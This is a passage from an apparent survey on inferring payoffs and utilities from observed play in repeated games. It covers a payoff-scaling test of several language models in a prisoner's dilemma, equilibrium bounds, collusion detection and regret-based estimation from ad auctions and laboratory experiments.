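| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) | 19.0 |
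| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) | 63.6 |

A gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages would appear even if the scale had no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. No shuffle matched the real gap for four models, while about one in 500 did for Claude, whose gap was the smallest.

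GPT and Grok cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five models' results gave a gap of 15 points, whereas the individual models' gaps averaged 25. The gap also depended on the language of the prompt, and ranged from 8 points for Qwen in French to 86 for Grok in English.

The effect appeared in the first round, before the players had any history to respond to. Grok's opening cooperation varied by 76 points across the payoff scales and Gemini's by 37, so the models were reacting to the prompt and not only to how the game unfolded. In later rounds, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous action than on their partner's, although for Claude the difference was small. This gives little support to the idea that their cooperation rested on the threats and rewards that sustain a repeated-game equilibrium.

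The personas, lines telling a model it was cooperative or selfish, produced the oddest result. The table shows how much more a model cooperated, in percentage points, when told it was cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Multiplier 0.1 or less | Multiplier 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |
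| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

When no penalty exceeded 1, every model cooperated less after being told that it was cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok, which did the opposite of the instruction at every scale, may have taken it to mean cooperating with the interrogators. That would be a sensible reading of the story, but it doesn't explain why the instruction's effect on Claude and Gemini reversed when only the size of the penalties changed.

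### What the test can and cannot establish

The models knew that the game had ten rounds, so the usual unravelling argument predicts that selfish players would defect throughout. The test doesn't depend on that argument. Rescaling should make no difference to players who care only about the penalties and ignore how the numbers look, however they weigh those penalties or reason about the game. Because the length was fixed and announced, the results don't measure how the models value an uncertain future.

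The interrogation story and the persona did not grow with the penalties, so a less damaging interpretation is possible. Suppose a player in one round of the running example has a persona that favours cooperation, and gets a fixed utility of 3 from acting in line with it. When the payoffs are multiplied by m, cooperating yields m less than defecting, so the player cooperates when m is below 3 and defects when it is above. This player has stable preferences and fails the test only because its utility includes something the experimenter did not multiply. The value of m at which the player switches measures the utility it gets from following the persona, in units of the original payoffs.

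This fixed addition can reverse a choice between two options only once as the scale rises, because the difference in utility is linear in m. Grok's behaviour is hard to reconcile with that, since in all five languages its cooperation fell when the multiplier went from 0.25 to 0.5 and recovered at 1, then fell again from 10 to 100 and recovered at 1,000. Judging from Han and colleagues' figures, most of the change came from players told they were cooperative, whose cooperation went from 77% to 40% and back to 75% across the three largest scales. The particular numbers seem to have affected Grok's choices.

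The effect may arise because models process decimals differently from whole numbers, since much of the change occurred at multipliers of 1 or less. When Han and colleagues checked one aspect of this with Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by about 10. So the number of decimal places can't explain the effect in Gemini, but the check didn't cover the other models or other ways of writing numbers. Differences in how the companies trained their models may also contribute.

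The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but mistakenly told the model to maximise its reward. A model that took the numbers as rewards would be playing a different game, in which the action that Han and colleagues counted as cooperation is the selfish choice. The 2025 study's description of the game has a related problem, because it calls the penalties payoffs. The error in the prompts makes cooperation levels hard to compare between languages. It doesn't justify a model behaving differently when the numbers are rescaled within one language, because rescaling should make no difference whether the numbers are read as penalties or rewards.

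People seem to react to higher stakes quite differently from the models. In their review of the experiments, Han and colleagues describe modest effects that usually go in the same direction within a given game. Contributions to a public good hardly change, people dividing money give away a slightly smaller share, and people who can reject an unfair offer do so less often when a lot of money is at stake. These effects appear when the stakes are large relative to income. The models often reacted most to differences between tiny penalties, from which nobody stood to gain or lose anything.

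### Theories in which other changes are harmless

Which changes to the payoffs matter depends on the model of adaptation. Han and colleagues cite work by Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe on populations whose members learn by comparing only the payoffs they received most recently. When this comparison almost always favours the more successful player, whether conditional cooperation persists depends on the order of the payoffs, not on the sizes of the benefit and cost of cooperation. An observer who sees cooperation survive in such a population could learn how the outcomes rank but not the value of α.

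The size of the payoffs can also matter for good reason. In a finite population where players imitate those who earn more, and imitate more reliably when the difference is larger, multiplying the payoffs has the same effect as strengthening selection. Han and colleagues calculated that in their game this would raise the long-run share of players who always defect from 27% at the smallest scale to practically 100% at the largest. Among the language models, the share of games that most resembled constant defection instead fell from 44% to 28%. Players who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake would also respond to size, which makes it harder to estimate payoffs from errors.

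### What a failure means for inferring utilities

If an agent's choices change when only the units change, while its beliefs and way of choosing stay the same, no utility function defined on the stated payoffs alone can explain its behaviour at every scale. A change of units gives the agent no reason to expect different behaviour from its partner. If it does expect this when the numbers are larger, its beliefs could explain the change in its choices, but beliefs that vary with the units are as much of a problem for inference as a utility function that does.

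In English, Grok cooperated in 14% of its choices when the payoff multiplier was 0.01 and in all of them when it was 1,000. An observer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model is selfish, while one who saw only the second might conclude that it is generous or patient. Either utility function would fit the data it was inferred from but mispredict the other set. Adding more games at one scale would make the estimate more precise but would not make it apply to other scales.

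It is better to run the scaling test before estimating anything, separately for each model and prompt. If the agent fails, the observer can add terms for the story or the instructions and check whether they predict its choices at a payoff scale not used to fit them. If they don't, the estimate describes the agent's behaviour under only one presentation of the game, and the observer should report the payoff scale with it. The test is cheap to run on language models, as Han and colleagues' whole study cost less than $160.

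Passing the test is informative only if the agent could easily have failed. An agent that always defects or always cooperates, whatever the payoffs, would pass at every scale. The test is most sensitive when the agent is close to indifferent. In the running example at δ = 0.75, one would tell a selfish player that the partner is grim with a probability just above or just below 1/3, and check that the player switches at the same probability after every payoff is multiplied by 100.

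## Bounding payoffs from the record of play

An observer who has only the record and cannot change the game can still bound α by assuming that the players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Abito and Chen replace the players' unknown expectations about later rounds with the best and worst payoffs that an equilibrium could give. The values of α and δ consistent with the data and the assumptions form the identified set, and identification is partial when this set contains more than one value.

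### The deviation inequality

The method relies on the one-stage deviation principle. In a repeated game with discounting, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by deviating from them for one round and then returning to them. The observer can therefore ignore deviations in more than one round.

It helps to work with average payoffs, which are total payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ, so that receiving α in every round is worth α. If both players cooperate in some round of the running example, each must find cooperating at least as good as defecting once:

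(1 − δ)α + δv ≥ (1 − δ)2 + δv′.

Here v is the player's average payoff from the next round onwards if both cooperate now, and v′ is that average if the player defects now. The observer sees neither value. Under the grim strategy v would be α and v′ would be 0, but the players may be using other strategies.

The observer does know that v′ can't be below 0, the minmax payoff, and that v can't exceed the most one player can get while the other still averages at least 0. To reach that maximum, the players mix rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds in which one exploits the other. If exploitation takes up a share s of the rounds, the exploited player averages (1 − s)α − s, which falls to 0 when s = α/(1 + α). The exploiter then averages

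(1 − s)α + 2s = 3α/(1 + α).

At α = 1, for instance, the exploiter takes advantage of the other in half of the rounds and averages 1.5. Putting the best v and the worst v′ into the inequality gives a condition that any observed mutual cooperation must meet:

δ/(1 − δ) × 3α/(1 + α) ≥ 2 − α.

At δ = 0.5, this becomes α² + 2α − 2 ≥ 0, so α must be at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Abito and Chen assume from the start that α lies between 0.5 and 2. Above 0.5, the pair earns more from mutual cooperation than from a round in which one exploits the other. The record therefore rules out values of α between 0.5 and 0.73.

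A round in which only one player cooperates gives a different condition. The lone cooperator loses 1 now and could have had 0 by defecting, so

δ/(1 − δ) × 3α/(1 + α) ≥ 1.

Since α is below 2, the best continuation is also below 2, and the condition fails for every δ below 1/3. If the observer knows that the players' δ is below 1/3, a single round of one-sided cooperation refutes the model.

| δ | Lowest α if both cooperate in some round | Lowest α if one cooperates alone in some round |
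|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | Impossible |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | No restriction |
| 0.6 or more | No restriction | No restriction |

The bounds on α loosen quickly as δ rises, because a patient player will accept almost any loss now for a good enough continuation. From δ = 0.6 upwards, neither kind of cooperation bounds α. Mutual defection doesn't bound α at any δ, since defecting for ever is an equilibrium whatever α is. An observer who doesn't know δ can only infer a region of (α, δ) pairs.

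### Tightening the bounds

Abito and Chen point out that their set is not sharp, meaning it contains some parameter values that no equilibrium could reconcile with the data. In the running example, one reason is that the condition for mutual cooperation lets each player expect the best possible continuation, but the two players can't both have it, since each gets it by exploiting the other. Szydłowski (2022), in *Empirical Framework for Two-Player Repeated Games with Random States*, makes this point about repeated games in general and works with the two players' continuation payoffs as a pair.

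The correction is large in the running example. The players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 2α, so after a round of mutual cooperation at least one of them expects α or less. That player will cooperate only if α ≥ 2(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5, the lower bound on α rises from 0.73 to 1, and the record now restricts α for any δ below 0.75. The grim strategy gave the same condition, but the observer now needs to assume only that the players don't randomise, not that anyone is playing grim. No tighter bound is possible from a record of constant mutual cooperation, because two grim players could produce that record at any α that meets the condition.

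Other records need more work, because some payoffs that are feasible and above the minmax level can't arise in any equilibrium at the players' actual δ. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti published a method in 1990 for finding the payoffs that can. It starts with all feasible payoff pairs that give each player at least the minmax payoff. It then removes every pair that the players could not obtain by choosing actions now that neither wants to deviate from, followed by a continuation payoff pair still on the list. Other pairs may have relied on a removed pair as their continuation, so the step repeats until no more pairs are removed. The pairs that remain are the equilibrium payoffs.

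The values α = 1.1 and δ = 0.4 satisfy both of Abito and Chen's conditions. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 0.9 now, so needs a continuation payoff at least 0.9 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.35 better than the punishment. Two players would need 2.7 between them, but they can share at most 2.2, so they never both cooperate. Without mutual cooperation, they can share at most 1 per round. A lone cooperator would need a continuation payoff of at least 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, more than both players could get together, so only mutual defection is left. An observer who sees one act of cooperation from players with δ = 0.4 can therefore exclude α = 1.1, although the simpler bounds allow it.

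Computing the whole set of equilibrium payoffs can be slow in larger games, and the observer has to repeat the computation for every candidate value of the parameters. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin developed an approximation in 2003, and Abreu and Sannikov developed a method for two-player games in 2014. The replication package for Abito and Chen's later article, *A Partial Identification Framework for Dynamic Games* (2022), includes code by Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov for games whose circumstances change from round to round. The original bounds require only the highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs, which may be much easier to find than the whole set.

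Bounds based on these two extremes still widen as players become more patient. Szydłowski used the extremes in place of the whole set of equilibrium payoffs when he simulated two firms that decide in every round whether to enter a market. The true value of the payoff parameter was 1. With one distribution of random profit shocks, the identified set ran from 0.92 to 1.10 at δ = 0.55, and from 0.76 to 1.89 at δ = 0.75.

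### Why exact frequencies add nothing by themselves

Suppose an observer watches many pairs of players with the same α and δ, and finds that 30% of them cooperate. The bound on α would be the same if 70% did, because the share depends on which equilibrium each pair is in, and the theory doesn't predict that. The bound follows only from the fact that some pairs cooperate, which means that cooperation must be possible in equilibrium.

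Frequencies become informative when something else varies in a known way. Suppose half of the pairs have δ = 0.25 and half have δ = 0.5, and the observer knows this but can't tell which pairs are which. If 40% of pairs cooperate, they could all be patient, so the simpler bounds require only that α be at least 0.73. If 70% cooperate, some of them must be impatient, and α must be at least 1.41. Abito and Chen's general method works the same way. The frequency of a pair of actions can't exceed the share of situations in which those actions could be equilibrium play, and can't fall below the share in which equilibrium requires them.

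With enough variation and an assumption about which equilibrium the players chose, the set can shrink to a point. Abito's 2015 draft of the paper has an example in which prisoners all play the grim strategy, in prisons with different discount factors. If the running example's players did this, and the observer saw everyone cooperate where δ was above 0.6 and nobody where it was below, α would have to be 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Both the variation and the assumption are necessary. If every prison had δ = 0.7, knowing that everyone played grim would show only that α was at least 0.6. Without the assumption about grim, the lack of cooperation below 0.6 would put no upper limit on α, because players can always be stuck in mutual defection.

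The variation also has to be large. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, studied games with a public state that changes as the players act, such as which airlines currently serve a route. They assumed that players respond only to the current state, which excludes grim strategies and makes identification much easier. Even so, in a single environment a player responds to an average over what the rival might do, so an observer can't separate the player's payoff when the rival enters from its payoff when the rival stays out. With two states and two actions each, and no restrictions on the payoffs, the observer needs at least three different patterns of rival behaviour and two different rules for how the state changes.

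Rivals who enter with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would technically supply the three patterns but reveal almost nothing. Liu and Lin prove that if the patterns are ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure an effect that depends on one rival's action, and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. They also studied American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter they examined, so they rarely observed how American behaved without it. Even the most favourable estimate of how Southwest's action affected American's payoffs had an interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour.

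### Detecting collusion

Such bounds could help a competition authority decide whether firms are colluding when it doesn't know their costs. In a draft paper, Abito simulates two firms that each choose between a low and a high quantity in every round. The true marginal cost is 0.5. The low quantity, 0.125, is each firm's share of what a monopolist would produce, and the high quantity, 0.167, is what each firm would produce in a one-shot Cournot equilibrium. The observer sees both quantities but doesn't know which outcomes they correspond to.

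In one version of the simulation, with δ = 0.5 and small random shocks to profit, the observed frequencies imply a marginal cost between 0.36 and 0.56. Firms with costs in that range would each produce between 0.11 and 0.16 if they colluded perfectly, and between 0.147 and 0.213 in one-shot competition. The low quantity of 0.125 therefore falls only in the collusive range, and the high quantity only in the competitive range.

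At δ = 0.6, the range for marginal cost widens to 0.12–0.58. The observer can still tell that the low quantity isn't competitive, but the high one could now be competitive or collusive, because perfectly colluding firms with costs near 0.12 would each produce about 0.22. Large shocks widen the range more. When their standard deviation is 1, about 32 times the monopoly profit per firm, some versions of the simulation allow any marginal cost between 0 and 1.

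The authority would need to know the quantities the firms chose, how often they chose each combination, the demand curve, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. The demand curve is especially important because, as Carvajal and colleagues showed, every set of price and output figures is consistent with joint profit maximisation if the observer knows neither demand nor costs. Abito's simulation also assumes unlimited data and punishments no harsher than a return to competition. Harsher punishments are possible in theory, and allowing them would widen the bounds.

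Real data can leave the strategic part of a payoff almost completely undetermined while giving good estimates of the rest. Szydłowski studied American Airlines and Southwest on 244 routes to and from Dallas between 1993 and 2017. For much of that time, a law, the Wright Amendment, restricted flights from one of the city's airports. He allowed for collusive equilibria but assumed the same equilibrium applied on every route. The table gives his 95% confidence intervals.

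| Quantity | One-shot equilibrium | Repeated game, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payoff from serving a route alone | −0.22 to 0.00 | −37.26 to 33.92 |
| Effect of market size on payoff | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| Effect of the law on payoff | −1.39 to −1.32 | −0.66 to −0.53 |
| Change in share of routes unserved if the law had stayed | +23 to +34 points | 0 to +10 points |

Either a repeated-game equilibrium or a high payoff from being alone on a route can explain why only one airline serves it, which is probably why the data don't fix even the sign of the first quantity. The effects of market size and the law are easier to measure because both differ observably between routes. The narrow intervals in the one-shot column depend on ruling out collusion in advance, so they are not better evidence. For the law, the intervals in the two columns don't overlap.

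### Estimating the set from a finite sample

So far the observer has known the true frequencies, or at least which actions have a positive probability. A finite record shows neither for certain. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, worked out how much data it takes to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit two players' behaviour. The players have n actions each and draw their actions in every round from the same Nash equilibrium of an unknown one-shot game. The observer sees only the actions and knows that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in either the true set or the estimated set matches some table in the other to within ε in every entry.

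Even when each player has only two actions, a tiny change in behaviour can reduce a wide range of possible payoffs to a single line. Suppose the opponent always plays the left column and the player always plays the bottom row. The observer can conclude only that bottom pays at least as much as top against left, so the advantage of bottom could be anything from 0 to 2. Now suppose the player plays top once in 10,000 rounds on average. A player in equilibrium who uses both rows must be indifferent between them, so the advantage must be exactly 0. A table with payoffs against left of 1 for bottom and −1 for top belongs to the first set, but every table in the second set differs from it by at least 1 in some entry.

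In a record of 1,000 rounds, the second player would probably never play top, and the two records would be identical. The observer would need about 30,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing top at least once, or about 3 million if the player chose it once in a million rounds. Barbara and colleagues use this example to prove that no fixed number of rounds is enough, because the player might be using some action too rarely for it to show up in the record.

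Their first way out is to assume a minimum probability, π, for every action that a player uses at all. The number of rounds required, with a probability ρ of failure, is then proportional to

log(1/ρ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/ρ))/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use, and it is roughly proportional to 1/π. The second is the cost of measuring how often they use them, so halving the permitted error quadruples it. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. The method that achieves this rate is simple, since it takes the observed frequencies as the players' true strategies and lists every payoff table for which they would be an equilibrium. A set of linear inequalities describes the list.

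The other solution is to require only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount τ by switching. In the example, a player who chooses top with probability π loses π times the advantage of bottom. With τ = 0.2 and π = 0.05, that loss is at most 0.1, which is below τ, so the player no longer has to be indifferent and the advantage can again be as high as 2. The sets of possible payoffs are now nearly the same for players who never choose top and those who rarely do.

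For small ε, the number of rounds required is proportional to (n + log(1/ρ))/(ε²τ), so a tolerance τ ten times smaller requires ten times as many rounds. Suppose τ = 0.1. If the player chooses top with probability 0.05, the advantage of bottom can be as high as 2, but at 0.065 it can't exceed 0.1/0.065, or about 1.54. The observer has to tell these two probabilities apart, and smaller probabilities take more rounds to measure with the same relative accuracy.

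I would usually choose the tolerance over the minimum probability, because an observer rarely has grounds for saying how likely a player's least likely action is. If the players are in an exact equilibrium, their true payoffs still belong to the larger set that the tolerance allows, but that set also includes payoffs that exact equilibrium would exclude.

### When players respond to the past

Barbara and colleagues' guarantees don't carry over to players who condition on history, because each round in their model is an independent draw from the same strategies. Suppose two players of the running example take turns exploiting each other. Each cooperates half the time, so an observer who treated the rounds as independent would conclude that each is indifferent between cooperating and defecting against an opponent who cooperates half the time. That requires (α − 1)/2 = 1, or α = 3, which is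 outside the possible range. The observer would at least have reason to doubt that the choices were independent, because independent players would both cooperate in about a quarter of the rounds, and these two never do.

There is no such warning when both players cooperate in every round, because an unchanging record is consistent with independent choices. A one-shot analysis, like Samuelson's method applied round by round, would put α at 2 or more, but α can be as low as 1 if the players are patient strategists with δ = 0.5. The mistake would remain undetected however many more rounds of mutual cooperation were observed.

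## Replacing equilibrium with a model of learning or error

An observer who doubts that the players are in equilibrium can instead assume a rule for how they learn or make mistakes, and look for payoffs under which players following that rule would have produced the observed behaviour. These methods usually give a single estimate of the payoffs rather than a range. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rule, and under nearly every rule in use, players ignore how their current actions affect what others do later.

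### Values that keep regret low

Search engines auction the ad positions next to their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and each click costs the advertiser the smallest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine sees every bid but doesn't know what a click is worth to the advertiser. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, inferred these values by assuming only that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret.

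An advertiser who values a click at v has regret of at most ε if, for every fixed bid b,

v·ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε.

Here ΔP(b) is how many more clicks the advertiser would have received, and ΔC(b) is how much more it would have paid, if it had always bid b and everyone else's bids had stayed the same.

Suppose an advertiser received 100 clicks for $100, and only two other bids matter. The higher one would have brought 120 clicks for $150, so the advertiser passed up 20 more clicks for another $50, and v is at most 2.50 + ε/20. The lower one would have brought 70 clicks for $55, so the advertiser paid $45 for the other 30 clicks, and v is at least 1.50 − ε/30. With no regret (ε = 0), a click is worth between $1.50 and $2.50. If the observer allows $15 of regret over the whole period (ε = 15), the range widens to between $1.00 and $3.25.

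For some records, no value gives zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $120, the upper limit becomes 1.00 + ε/20, which is below the lower limit until ε reaches 6. The smallest regret consistent with the record is then $6, at a value of $1.30.

Each alternative bid rules out the pairs (v, ε) on one side of a straight line. The remaining pairs form a convex region that widens as ε grows, and the point with the smallest ε gives the value with the least regret. Nekipelov et al. proved that, under mild conditions on how clicks and costs vary with the bid, the error in estimating this region from N sampled auctions shrinks in proportion to (log N/N)^(1/3). An earlier method that assumed equilibrium achieved a rate of N^(−1/3) under similar conditions, so the weaker assumption about behaviour requires little extra data.

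Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of bidding on Bing by nine advertisers, all of whom changed their bids often. For each listing, they chose the value with the smallest regret as a share of the best payoff from a fixed bid. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value. About 30% of listings had almost zero or negative regret. Regret can be negative because an advertiser who changes its bids at the right moments can do better than any fixed bid. Regret in the other listings was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, and the researchers suggest that bidders were still learning in those listings.

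Low regret at the inferred value is weak evidence that an advertiser learned well, because the method picks the value that makes regret smallest. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) points out that the advertiser's actual regret cannot be lower. The paper applies the method to estate agents who bid for advertising space on the property website Zillow.

The same assumption can be used outside auctions. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, proved that players have no regret in the long run exactly when the frequencies of their joint actions approach a set of distributions called Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. In such a distribution, no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action, given their private information. The frequencies may keep moving within the set, so the method produces bounds. Lomys and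 Magnolfi applied it to the largest sellers on Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones, and the results implied average margins of $21 to $51 per phone.

### Testing the regret method in the laboratory

Nobody knew what a click was worth to the advertisers on Bing, but Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on laboratory auctions in which the experimenters had assigned the values. The 120 subjects played in 24 sessions, each with five bidders and 1,500 auctions. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the bidder. Nisan and Noti estimated these values from the second half of each session, after the subjects had gained some experience.

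Half of the sessions used a payment rule under which bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, so an analyst who assumes equilibrium can estimate a subject's value by averaging their bids. Both this and the regret method had a root-mean-square percentage error of 23.4%. The other half used a payment rule like Bing's, which has many equilibria. The regret method's error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods based on equilibrium, but only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant. The subjects never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as the session went on.

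All the methods did worst with the bidders who had the lowest values. These subjects kept overbidding and lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest values lost less than 6%. The overbidding raised the regret method's estimates of their values, and under the Bing-like rule its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the truth. Because the experimenters assigned values at random, differences in the subjects' character or education can't explain the pattern. Nisan and Noti think these bidders were frustrated because they kept ending up in the worst positions.

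Jalaly and colleagues suggested two reasons why the problem might be smaller elsewhere. Real advertisers can leave a market that frustrates them, while the subjects were paid to stay. They also attributed the problem partly to the method in an earlier version of the study, which minimised regret relative to the value and so favoured high values. This second reason doesn't seem to explain the problem fully, since the 2018 version minimises absolute regret and still overestimates the low values.

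### Quantal regret

A player who reduces regret imperfectly may have a true value some way from the one that minimises it. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti therefore assumed that players are more likely to produce sequences of actions with lower regret, and averaged over all the candidate values. If x is the unknown payoff and R(x) is the player's average regret per round if that payoff is x, the estimate is

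x̂ = Σ x·e^(−κR(x)) / Σ e^(−κR(x)),

where the sums run over an allowed range of values. A larger κ puts more weight on values with low regret, and as κ grows without limit the estimate approaches the value that minimises regret.

The following game shows how this differs from assuming equilibrium. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and x is unknown.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
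|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | x | 0 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the column player chooses Left and Right equally often, and the row player chooses Up in 73% of rounds, independently of the column player's choice. Up then earns x/2 on average and Down earns 2. In a Nash equilibrium, the row player must be indifferent between the two actions, so x = 4. Regret is zero at x = 4, so the smallest-regret method gives the same answer. Neither method uses how much more often the row player chose Up than Down.

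Quantal regret does use the frequency of each action. If x is above 4, the player's mistake is playing Down, which happens in only 27% of rounds, so regret is 0.135 for every unit by which x exceeds 4. If x is below 4, the mistake is playing Up, and regret is 0.365 for every unit by which x falls short of 4. Values above 4 therefore get more weight. With κ = 3 and an allowed range from 0 to 22, the estimate is about 5.6. The estimate also depends on the range the observer chooses, and falls to 5.1 if the range stops at 10.

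### Inverting models of error

In the quantal response model, the player chooses Up with probability

e^(λx/2) / (e^(λx/2) + e^(2λ)),

where the precision λ determines how strongly a difference in expected payoff affects the choice. Taking logarithms of the odds gives λ(x/2 − 2) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 0.99, so

x ≈ 4 + 1.99/λ.

The estimate is about 6 at λ = 1 and about 8 at λ = 0.5, because a less precise player needs a larger incentive to choose Up 73% of the time. The record is the same in both cases, so the assumed precision determines how far the estimate is from the Nash value of 4.

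This calculation uses the column player's observed frequencies. One could instead compute the equilibrium of both players for every candidate x and compare it with the record, but this also requires a model of the column player's payoffs. Bland and Turocy compare the two approaches in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*.

In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) estimated payoffs from behaviour by inverting quantal response and three other models of imperfect play, which economists had developed to predict behaviour from known payoffs. In one of them, action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls a sample of the opponent's past actions and chooses the best response to it. With a sample of 12, the row player chooses Up when the number of Lefts, k, satisfies kx > 4(12 − k). If x is between 4 and 5.6, this takes at least six Lefts, and the player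 chooses Up 61% of the time. If x is between 5.6 and 8, five are enough, and the share is 81%. At exactly 5.6, five Lefts produce a tie, and the share is 71%, the closest the model can get to the observed 73%, so the estimate of x is 5.6. If the observed share had been 77%, every x between 5.6 and 8 would have given the best fit, and Noti's rule is to take the midpoint, 6.8.

In payoff-sampling equilibrium, the player instead recalls a sample of payoffs from each action and chooses the action with the higher total. With six payoffs per action, the estimate in the example is 6.

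The fourth model, impulse-balance equilibrium, is based on hindsight. A player who chose Up and sees the other player choose Right feels an impulse towards Down, because Down would have given a higher payoff. The size of the impulse depends on the difference in payoff. In equilibrium, the expected impulses in the two directions are equal. The model gives extra weight to losses, which it measures against the payoff the player could have guaranteed by sticking to one action.

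| Assumption | Estimate of x |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, or smallest regret | 4.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 2 | 5.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 6.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Quantal regret, κ = 3, range 0 to 22 | 5.6 |
| Quantal regret, κ = 1, range 0 to 22 | 8.0 |
| Action sampling, 12 observations | 5.6 |
| Payoff sampling, 6 per action | 6.0 |

### Recovering payoffs that the experimenters knew

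To compare the methods, Noti used experiments by Selten and Chmura in which people played 12 games with two actions per player. Each of the 108 sessions had four row players and four column players, who played for 200 rounds. Noti hid one of the game's eight payoffs at a time, estimated it from the average frequencies of play in the session, and compared the estimate with the true payoff. All payoffs were between 0 and 22.

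| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Every alternative was clearly more accurate than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error, which penalises large errors heavily, but its advantage was statistically significant only against impulse balance and Nash equilibrium. The four behavioural models came within 3 of the truth slightly more often than quantal regret but also made more large errors. Averaging over the whole range probably makes quantal regret's estimates less extreme, but also less often near-exact. An observer who needs to avoid large errors would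 prefer quantal regret, while one who can check the estimates another way might prefer action sampling.

The comparison gave three of the behavioural models an advantage, because Noti set λ to 1.05 and the sample sizes to 12 and 6, the values that had best fit the same experiments when the payoffs were known. An observer trying to infer the payoffs can't choose parameters this way. For quantal regret, Noti used a rule of thumb, κ = 3, and choosing κ for each game from the other 11 games didn't change the conclusions. Each estimate also required knowing the other seven payoffs, including the player's other three, which is far more than an observer usually knows.

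### Separating payoffs from precision

An analyst who knows some of the payoffs can also estimate λ, provided the opponent's behaviour varies. In the worked example, x = 6 with λ = 1 and x = 8 with λ = 0.5 both predict that the row player chooses Up 73% of the time. If the column player switched to choosing Left in 75% of rounds, the first pair would predict Up 97% of the time and the second 92%, so a second set of rounds could distinguish them.

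If none of the payoffs is known, no amount of variation is enough to separate λ from the scale of the payoffs. Choice probabilities in the quantal response model depend only on λ multiplied by the payoffs, so doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves all behaviour unchanged. When one station owner responds erratically to a rival's prices and another responds reliably, an observer can't tell whether the first is careless or has less at stake.

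Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, avoid the problem by assuming that λ is known. They study zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, in which each player gets a bonus for choosing more randomly. These games have a single equilibrium, in which both players follow the quantal response formula, with a larger bonus corresponding to a lower λ. For each action a, the expected payoff gap between a and action 1 equals

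(1/λ)·ln(probability of a / probability of action 1).

The equations are linear in the payoffs, so ordinary least squares can solve them. But there are too few to determine an unrestricted payoff table. If each player has 10 actions, the table has 100 entries and the equilibrium supplies only 18 equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features of the actions, with unknown weights. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise, the method reports a set of possible weights. The logarithm also causes problems with rare actions, because an action that never appears in the record would seem to have an infinitely low payoff.

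*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates the weights and the precision λ together. It first uses least squares to find the weights multiplied by λ, then fixes the scale by assuming that the weight vector has a known Euclidean length, such as 1. This works if the equations determine the weights and the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

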